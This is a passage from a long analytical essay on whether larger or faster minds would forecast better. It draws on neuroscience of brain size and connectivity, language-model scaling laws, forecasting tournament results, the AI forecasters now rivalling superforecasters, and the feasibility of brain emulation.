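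Genç and colleagues suggest that sparse circuits are more efficient. A young brain grows far more synapses than it keeps, and removing the surplus may help it separate signals from noise. But the researchers inferred how neurons branch from scans of how water moves through tissue. The study also compared people at a single point in time, so it can't show that pruning raised anyone's score.

Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, measured 72 neurons from 25 patients. The neurons came from healthy cortex that surgeons had removed to reach diseased tissue underneath while treating epilepsy or tumours. Patients with higher IQs tended to have neurons with longer and more branched dendrites (the branches that receive signals). The correlation between dendrite length and IQ was 0.51, but with only 25 patients, the true correlation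 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.75.

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. A large neuron can have long dendrites even if the tissue around it has few branches for its volume. The advantage of large neurons may also have little to do with how many inputs they have. In computer simulations by Goriounova and colleagues, neurons with larger dendritic trees could follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, compared with about 200 for smaller ones.

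In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) used scans of 38,824 people to trace likely routes through the white matter, the bundles of fibres that link distant brain areas. People with one standard deviation more traced connections scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on general ability. But larger brains produce more traces, and when the researchers corrected for the volume of each region, the average regional association fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Ability was also related to how well organized the fibres appeared to be, and that measure was only weakly related to brain size.

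These studies give little reason to expect that doubling every connection in an emulated brain would improve its predictions. Development and learning add useful connections and remove useless ones, and doubling every connection would do neither.

### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Humans can do far more than chimpanzees, and their brains are about four times as large. Yudkowsky, who uses human evolution to argue that an intelligence explosion is possible, says this fourfold difference tells us very little about how much ability extra hardware adds, because most of what separates the two species is almost certainly the brain's methods rather than its size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

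His positive claim is only that the path from *Australopithecus*, an ancestor with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to modern humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with better methods along the way. This counts against the idea that each equal step in ability needs, say, ten times as much hardware. Under that rule, a fourfold increase would have produced only 0.6 of a step.

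Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking had stopped being useful, or more neurons had stopped adding to thinking, the brain should have shrunk and left the energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, so the additional tissue must still have been worth the energy it used. This argument implies that the returns were positive, but not how large they were. It also measures them in surviving offspring, which is only loosely connected to accurate forecasting, and Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

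Much else changed besides size. Humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, if the chimpanzee estimate is right. But human cortical neurons have more branches, and Schmidt and Polleux cite findings of up to 40% more synapses along a given stretch of dendrite. The number of synapses in chimpanzees peaks at three to five years of age and falls to its adult level by the end of adolescence. In humans, pruning continues into the third decade of life, so experience has longer to shape the brain.

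Humans also have language, writing and a much larger population. A person who predicts an eclipse uses records and mathematics that thousands of other people produced. Yudkowsky grants that some of this may have been a one-time gain, because a species can cross the threshold of accumulating knowledge only once. A brain four times larger than ours might not bring another such jump. He adds that we may be barely past that threshold, since people still can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another.

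### Physical costs that an artificial brain can avoid

A brain with a thousand times as many neurons as ours, built in the same way, would weigh about 1.4 tonnes and consume about 20 kilowatts. It would also be about ten times as wide, so signals would take ten times as long to cross it.

Thicker axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, would shorten the delay but use more energy and space. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain became twice as wide, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. At that rate, its axons would need to be four times as wide. They would also be twice as long, so each would take up 32 times as much space, in a brain with only eight times the volume.

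Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to cancel the delay. Their neurons also form specialized groups, with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Even so, white matter takes up a larger share of larger brains. Limiting long connections also has a drawback, because it makes the routes between brain areas less direct. In brain scans from 2009, people with more direct routes tended to have higher IQs, and in a separate study of 29 people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory.

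Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances between them, but noise limits how thin their axons can be. Neurons produce signals with ion channels, protein valves that heat can open by accident. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false signal in an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Simon Laughlin, the neuroscientist behind these calculations, doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do and expects diminishing returns instead.

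An emulated brain isn't limited by the size of a skull or the supply of food. The delay between two simulated neurons is a number in the program, so an engineer can add neurons without increasing the delays between the others, as long as the computer is fast enough. A new connection uses memory but doesn't take space from other parts of the brain. An engineer can also remove the noise that real ion channels produce and test whether the brain works better without it.

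Artificial brains still have to move data, which takes time and energy and becomes harder as the machine grows. The number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of neurons. With a thousand times as many neurons, each would need a thousand times as many connections to reach the same share of the brain, and the total would rise a millionfold. If each neuron kept the same number of connections, the total would rise only a thousandfold, but each neuron would directly reach a thousandth of the share it reached before. Designing any very large brain therefore means choosing which parts can communicate directly.

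### Wolfram's brain with 100 trillion neurons

Wolfram expects that a brain with 100 trillion neurons instead of 100 billion, but the same general design, would have more concepts. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, and he wonders whether a larger brain could handle millions. Artificial neural networks already form millions of internal categories, most of which have no name in any human language. A larger brain might also control machines with too many moving parts for us to coordinate, and find analogies between subjects that no one person has time to learn.

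Wolfram gives an argument for only part of this. No brain of any size can find a general shortcut through a computationally irreducible process, and he uses the same theory to argue that a finite brain will always leave further regularities undiscovered. The rest is conjecture, as he often says. He suspects that reaching higher levels of abstraction takes a mixture of education and brain capacity, and says we have no way to know how many concepts would be useful. He also expects a larger brain to make decisions more slowly, since it would have more data to process.

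Wolfram's evidence for thresholds is thin. He says that compositional language, which builds new meanings by combining words, is possible with 100 billion neurons but apparently not with a cat's 100 million or so. (Counts by the method used on the whale give about 250 million for a cat's cortex alone.) Elephants have more neurons than people, but nobody has found such a language in them. Wolfram also allows that cats and dogs may lack it only because their bodies can't produce speech.

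More concepts would improve forecasts if they separated cases that we lump together. Suppose half of all protests of a certain kind lead to a general strike. A forecaster who knows only this gives 50% each time and scores 1 bit. If a larger brain could distinguish two equally common types, one leading to a strike 80% of the time and the other 20%, its average score would improve to 0.72 bits. But it would need enough past protests of each type to learn the difference. Each division leaves fewer examples in each group, so a mind with millions of concepts and one lifetime of experience could end up with many categories that had very few examples.

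### Scaling laws for language models

Language models offer the only detailed measurements of how prediction improves with size. A model's size is the number of its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

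error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor that remains however large N and D become. The second term is the extra error from having too few weights, and the third is the extra error from having too little text.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Their corrected version is

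error = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

This gives the log score per token in natural-logarithm units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The table applies it to a model the size of Chinchilla, the 2022 study's main model, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model | Floor | Size term | Data term | Total, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
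| Chinchilla's size and data | 2.62 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 times the weights | 2.62 | 0.011 | 0.108 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 times the text | 2.62 | 0.118 | 0.009 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 times both | 2.62 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 2.64 |

A thousandfold increase in size divides the size term by about 11 and leaves the floor and the data term unchanged. The total falls by 0.107 bits, or just under 4%. This increase in size with no added data is the nearest available equivalent of Wolfram's larger brain living through one ordinary lifetime. Another thousandfold increase would lower the total by less than 0.01 bits.

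A gain of 0.107 bits per token raises the probability of each actual token by about 8% on average, and over 100 tokens the larger model gives the actual passage about 1,700 times as much probability. For a model that starts with one billion weights and uses the same training text, a thousandfold increase in weights would remove 0.47 bits per token, more than four times the 0.107-bit gain.

The calculation goes far beyond the evidence, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion weights and this one has 70 trillion. The floor is also uncertain. With the original constants it is 2.44 bits instead of 2.62, a difference larger than the whole gain from the thousandfold increase. E is the floor for one family of models on one kind of text, not the irreducible uncertainty of language, so a better method might get below it.

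The sudden improvements that impress Wolfram can appear even when the underlying curve is smooth. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of attempts, while one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds on 60%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a new ability.

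### What newer work has changed

The 2022 law describes models that see most of their training text only once. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with unlimited computing but limited text. They used 200 million tokens, about twice the number of words an English-speaking child has met by age 12. Larger models that reread this text eventually began to memorize it and predicted new text worse. Larger size helped steadily only after the researchers penalized large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the error further than enlarging a single model could. The researchers estimated that all their improvements together could match the standard method with about a fifth as much text.

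In the thought experiment, the data term therefore depends on how the brain learns as well as on how much experience it has. A larger brain that learned exactly as we do might overfit, mistaking the accidents of its one life for general rules, but the same brain could get more from that life if it had a better way of learning.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) proposed a reason why size helps. A network has to represent many more features of language than it has independent dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In their simplified model, doubling the network's width halves this interference, and the errors of real language models fell with width at about that rate. This gives some support to Wolfram's guess that a larger brain could keep more concepts distinct, although the explanation concerns artificial networks.

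Size has also become harder to state as one number. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. The lookup tables that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2026 add weights with almost no extra calculation. You can't distinguish a brain that knows more from one that does more work on each problem using a law with a single number, N, for size.

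Meanwhile, better methods have let smaller models perform as well as larger ones. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of weights needed to reach a given level on standard tests had been halving about every three and a half months. Those tests are an imperfect measure because some of their questions end up in training data. But the trend agrees with Yudkowsky's view that better methods mattered more than extra hardware in human evolution.

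### Why weights are not neurons

A weight is closer to a synapse than to a neuron, so a thousand times as many weights does not mean a thousand times as many neurons. In a typical language model, the number of weights grows with the number of layers times the square of their width. A model that is ten times as deep and ten times as wide has 1,000 times as many weights but only 100 times as many artificial neurons, each with ten times as many connections. The scaling law therefore combines the effects of more neurons and more connections per neuron, which the thought experiment tries to separate.

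An artificial neuron is also much simpler than a real one. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed rule to the sum, while the dendrites of a real neuron can do some computing too. Schmidt and Polleux describe human neurons in which a branch responds to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a simple artificial neuron can't do by itself. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it accurately.

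A synapse also differs from a language model's weight. It can strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second, while the model's weights normally stay fixed after training. But the model applies the same weights to every token in its context, and a brain would need separate synapses to process many words in parallel. So nobody can convert Wolfram's 100 trillion neurons into a value of N and use the curve to estimate the brain's prediction error.

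## How much better do abler forecasters predict human affairs?

Forecasting tournaments measure the value of ability more directly. The organisers put the same questions about elections, wars and prices to many people and later score the answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed deeply about the course of the cold war. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the experts' predictions were hardly more accurate than random guesses. Later tournaments found people who did much better, and since 2024 AI systems have been catching up with them.

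### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin, according to its leaders' account in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

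*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The 199 questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their probabilities as often as they liked. The researchers used the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score and averaged it over days, so people scored better if they were right early.

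The researchers assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers named the top 2% (60 people) superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

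| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, trained teams | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, trained teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

If every question had two possible answers, a well-calibrated forecaster who was 64% sure each time would score 0.46, and one who was 85% sure would score 0.25. In year 2, the superforecasters' forecasts in a question's first week were about as accurate as those of untrained people working alone in its last week. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book on the project that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, though both groups could read the same newspapers.

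Luck explains little of this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the first year's winners stayed accurate two years in a row. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

The gap overstates what native ability contributes, because the superforecasters also had strong teammates and worked harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61. In the middle weeks of year 2, trained teams had closed more than half of the gap between untrained forecasters working alone and superforecasters (0.11 of 0.20 points). They had closed less than a third of it in the first week, so teams probably help most once there is news to share.

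### What accurate forecasters have in common

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined which traits and habits correlated with accuracy among 743 of the participants. Frequent updating had the strongest correlation, at roughly 0.5. The correlation was about 0.3 for time spent deliberating, and about 0.2 each for fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and political knowledge.

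The correlation of 0.2 probably understates how much intelligence matters in the wider population, because the participants were above average and their narrow range of intelligence weakens the correlation. But it may also overstate the effect of extra intelligence alone. Intelligent people tend to know more about politics, and that knowledge accounts for part of the correlation.

How often people update their forecasts is an even less reliable guide to what a single change to a mind would achieve. Most people who revise often follow the news, and revising forecasts without fresh news doesn't make them more accurate. A mind running a million times faster could reconsider every question thousands of times a day and revise more often than any superforecaster, yet its forecasts might barely change.

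Subject knowledge can also matter less than one would expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

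AI progress is an exception. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters lean on base rates and expect the world to change slowly. This works well on most questions, but it hurts their accuracy in a field that is changing quickly.

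These traits reinforce one another, so we can't add up the correlations to predict how a redesigned mind would perform. The correlations also come only from within the human range, since nobody in the tournament had ten times the usual working memory.

### Bias, information and noise

In 2021 Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published a model to explain what superforecasters do better. In it, all the evidence bearing on an event adds up to one hidden quantity, and the event happens if that quantity is high enough. Each forecaster gets an incomplete and distorted reading of it. Bias is how far the readings are too high or too low on average. Information is how closely they follow the hidden quantity. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday after reading the same article.

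The researchers could not observe these parts directly, so they estimated them by comparing people's forecasts for events that happened with their forecasts for events that did not. They estimated that lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, more than either lower bias or better information. This was a surprise, because the training's designers had aimed mainly to reduce bias.

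The method cannot distinguish a careless guess from careful reasoning based on a clue that turns out to be worthless, so "noise" may include some honest mistakes about what matters.

A simpler version of the same idea works directly with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

expected score = uncertainty left by the information + 2 × (bias² + noise²)

where noise is the typical size of the random error. Suppose the available evidence divides questions into two equal groups, in which the event happens 80% and 20% of the time. A forecaster who uses it perfectly scores 0.32. Random errors of 15 percentage points add 0.045, and a constant lean of 10 points towards "yes" adds another 0.02, making 0.385. Removing both brings the score back to 0.32, and after that only better information can lower it.

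Noise and bias can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much reducing them can improve forecasts. The table gives a judgement of which part each enhancement would affect, based on the evidence for that enhancement, since nobody has applied the model to an enlarged mind.

| Enhancement | Most plausible effect | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Less noise, by averaging many fresh attempts; more information, by reading more sources | Mistakes that every attempt shares; the pace of news |
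| Working memory | Less noise, because the mind loses track of fewer considerations; some information from combinations of causes | Distraction; patterns that aren't real |
| Long-term memory | Less bias, from better base rates; more information, from more precedents | Precedents that go out of date |
| More neurons | More information, if the mind learns finer distinctions | Too few past cases of each kind |
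| Denser connections | Unclear | No good evidence that more is better |

Speed looks strong in the table partly because noise mattered so much to the superforecasters. But averaging one fast mind's attempts gives it no new evidence, whereas a team can pool evidence from different people. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the project averaged its volunteers' forecasts and then "extremized" the average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

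When forecasters have different evidence, their combined evidence can justify a more confident forecast than their average. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that takes them to 70%. Each piece gives odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the three together gives about 12.7 to 1. Someone with all three pieces should say 93%, though the average of the three forecasts is 70%. If the three people were copies of one mind that had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%.

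### AI forecasters since 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems. The test adds new questions every day from nine sources (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. Dataset questions are generated automatically from templates, using series such as share prices and economic statistics.

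ForecastBench's Brier scores count only one outcome, so the figures here are doubled to match the scale used above. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.234 after adjusting for question difficulty. A year later xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.204, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, put the superforecasters at 0.162 and estimated that the models were improving by about 0.032 a year. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year.

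By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the firm Cassi, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI with named makers to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

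In October, Harford reported scores on ForecastBench's newer index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant guess of 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9. That corresponds to a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary people.

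The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single point in time. Some superforecasters add, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. The institute accepts that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

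Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the difference between their log score and the professionals', where a log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave what happened about 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did, an advantage of 0.29 bits.

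| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus noted in 2025 that the bots had shown no clear improvement over the first four tournaments, but they then almost caught up with the professionals. In spring 2026 the bot team and the professional team had 99 questions in common, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and slightly ahead on questions that asked for a number (+3.5), although Metaculus warns in its *FutureEval Spring Results* that the samples are small.

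Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot over the summer, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, thinks their main advantage is speed and capacity. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, the firm's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

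This is the closest thing yet to a test of the fast mind. It suggests that the fast mind would gain more from checking sources that people don't have time to read than from thinking longer about the ones they have read. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a consistent finding from Metaculus, that adding good search and forecasting tools to a model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself.

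Prediction markets are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so anyone can match the market by copying the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price. None beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and a version of Cassi's system came closest. The correction is strict, so it could miss a small real advantage.

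There is also less evidence on less ordinary questions, such as conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first (for example, a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election). Decision-makers often need this kind most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement as the systems became more capable. They thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess how they compared with the average smart person.

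### Tests on past events

Forecasting tournaments are slow because the organisers have to wait to see what happens. Testing a model on past events takes an afternoon, but its training data may include the outcomes.

A model can learn the outcome during training if the text includes reports from after the event. A model with an earlier training cut-off can still find the answer when it searches the web, since a page dated before the event may carry a later correction or a sidebar of recent headlines. A later cut-off helps even if the model never sees the answer. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, says it can't rule out that one model did well in its tests because it knew the news of the preceding months better and so searched more effectively.

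A little leakage of answers can spoil a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, against a superforecaster median of 0.111 (both on the benchmark's own scale). A system exactly as good as the superforecasters would also score 0.108 if it knew the answers to 2.7% of the questions. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. The share of questions affected could be higher or lower, because one leaked page can reveal the answer to a question and many leaked pages can concern the same one. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, but said it was too small to distinguish their system's performance from the market's.

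Live tournaments prevent this kind of leakage, since nobody knows the answers yet. They are less useful for studying long horizons, because testing how well today's models forecast five years ahead means waiting until 2031, when the models will be obsolete.

### Is there much room above the best forecasters?

Ordinary people score 0.28 and superforecasters score 0.19, where lower is better. That gap mostly reflects the average forecaster's mistakes, so it isn't good evidence that a mind as far above the superforecasters as they are above the public would score 0.10.

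If the best possible score on these questions is 0.18, superforecasters have covered 90% of the distance from ordinary people to the limit, and even an enormously more capable mind could improve on their score by only 0.01. If the best possible score is 0.05, they have covered only 39% of the distance, and most of the possible improvement remains. The gap between superforecasters and the public is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much better a more capable mind could do.

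Models on ForecastBench improved by about the same amount each year as they approached the superforecasters, which gives some reason to expect further gains. The institute says that AI systems may go on to exceed human accuracy. But the trend can't continue for long. A forecaster that started at 0.162 and improved by 0.032 a year would be perfect in about five years, which is impossible for questions whose answers partly depend on chance. Improvement must eventually slow, and the trend so far doesn't show at what level of accuracy that will happen.

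Current systems also have faults that developers can probably fix. De Neufville mentions that they can't open some web pages that people can read, misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters notice. On at least one subject, the best forecasters were also far from the limit. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. It solved one by November. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but the errors Todd describes are nearly all in the same direction.

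One reason to think there is a nearby ceiling is that about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from reducing noise, which can improve forecasts only so much. Averaging bots' forecasts shows how quickly those gains can run out. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding bots beyond ten made the team worse, according to Metaculus, because the added bots were weaker and the remaining errors were probably ones the bots shared.

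Superforecasters, the best AI systems and market prices also reach nearly the same accuracy by different methods, as one would expect near a limit. Very different methods got similar scores in the Fragile Families Challenge too. But traders, superforecasters and AI systems could easily share blind spots, because they read the same news, the AI systems learned from human writing, and all of them are shown the market price on ForecastBench.

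Some questions seem to have been nearly impossible to forecast. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally, stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The death counted, and trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Nothing anyone could have read in September pointed to this incident. Mellers and colleagues concluded that nobody knows how close forecasters are to the best possible score.

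Comparing early forecasts with late ones is more informative. Superforecasters' average score was 0.25 in a question's first week, which in principle leaves a lot of room for improvement, but by the last week it was 0.07, which leaves almost none. If much abler forecasters are possible, their advantage should appear mainly in early forecasts. Averaging scores over all dates could hide that advantage, and so could using a benchmark with many questions about the coming week.

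Data on AI forecasters could answer more of this question. If stronger AI systems began to beat market prices on live questions, that would show that the prices had not reflected all the usable information. If successive models improved at short-range forecasts but not long-range ones, that would suggest a limit on long-range forecasting, at least with the evidence those models had.

The Forecasting Research Institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times from the same position to see how often each outcome follows. Alexander describes this as a way to test conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers could also estimate the best possible forecasting score for that position and measure how much of the remaining gap each stronger forecaster closes.

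## What can these thought experiments show about superintelligence?

Researchers can replay a game of Freeciv from a saved position as often as they like, but nobody can yet save a human mind and run it again at a different speed. The usual argument from a sped-up person to superintelligence therefore rests on premises, and it needs three of them:

1. A computer can reproduce a human brain closely enough to behave as that person would.
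2. The same program can run much faster than the brain without changing in any other way.
3. A person with vastly more time to think before every deadline could do much that nobody can do now.

If all three premises are true, something much more capable than any person is possible. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, since an engineer could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion at least 73%. The chance is possibly higher because the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false, for instance if engineers built a superintelligence that worked nothing like a brain.

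The argument's conclusion is only that such a mind is possible. It doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build one, or when. It also leaves the size of the advantage open, because the third premise includes the word "much" without specifying which tasks it applies to. For example, a sped-up person could prove a great many theorems in a morning and still have little to add to a forecast of a distant election. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes a similar position of Bostrom's, that we don't know how intelligent a brain or a machine can get, but we can be confident that machines can go much further than brains.

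### How close is anyone to running a person?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The thought experiment needs an emulation because it concerns how a person would handle questions they have never faced.

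Most progress so far has been in very small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some of its neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But the best simultaneous recordings cover only about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and they are usually too slow to catch individual firings.

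The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that working this out from structure is an unsolved problem. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

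Computing power is further along than brain mapping. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The network's layout came from brain scans that can't show individual synapses. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses by a fixed rule when it needs them instead of storing them all. There is no reason to think the network contains any person's memories or skills.

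Simulations of this kind have mostly run slower than real brains, except when the network was very small. The table compares two Japanese supercomputers, K and Fugaku, with two German systems designed for speed.

| System | What it simulated | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion simple neurons | 2,400 times slower than real time |
| Fugaku (2025) | 9 million detailed neurons, modelled on a mouse's cortex | About 32 times slower |
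| neuroAIx cluster (2023) | About 77,000 simple neurons | About 20 times faster |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 neurons, built as electronic circuits | About 1,000 times faster |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron in real time takes between 300,000 and 4 million calculations a second. If a human neuron takes the same, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take between 1% and 13% of LineShine's theoretical peak. Running it a million times faster would take between about 9,400 and 126,000 LineShines, each at its peak. Feng and colleagues reached only about 1% of their processors' peak, because simulated neurons send huge numbers of tiny messages across the machine.

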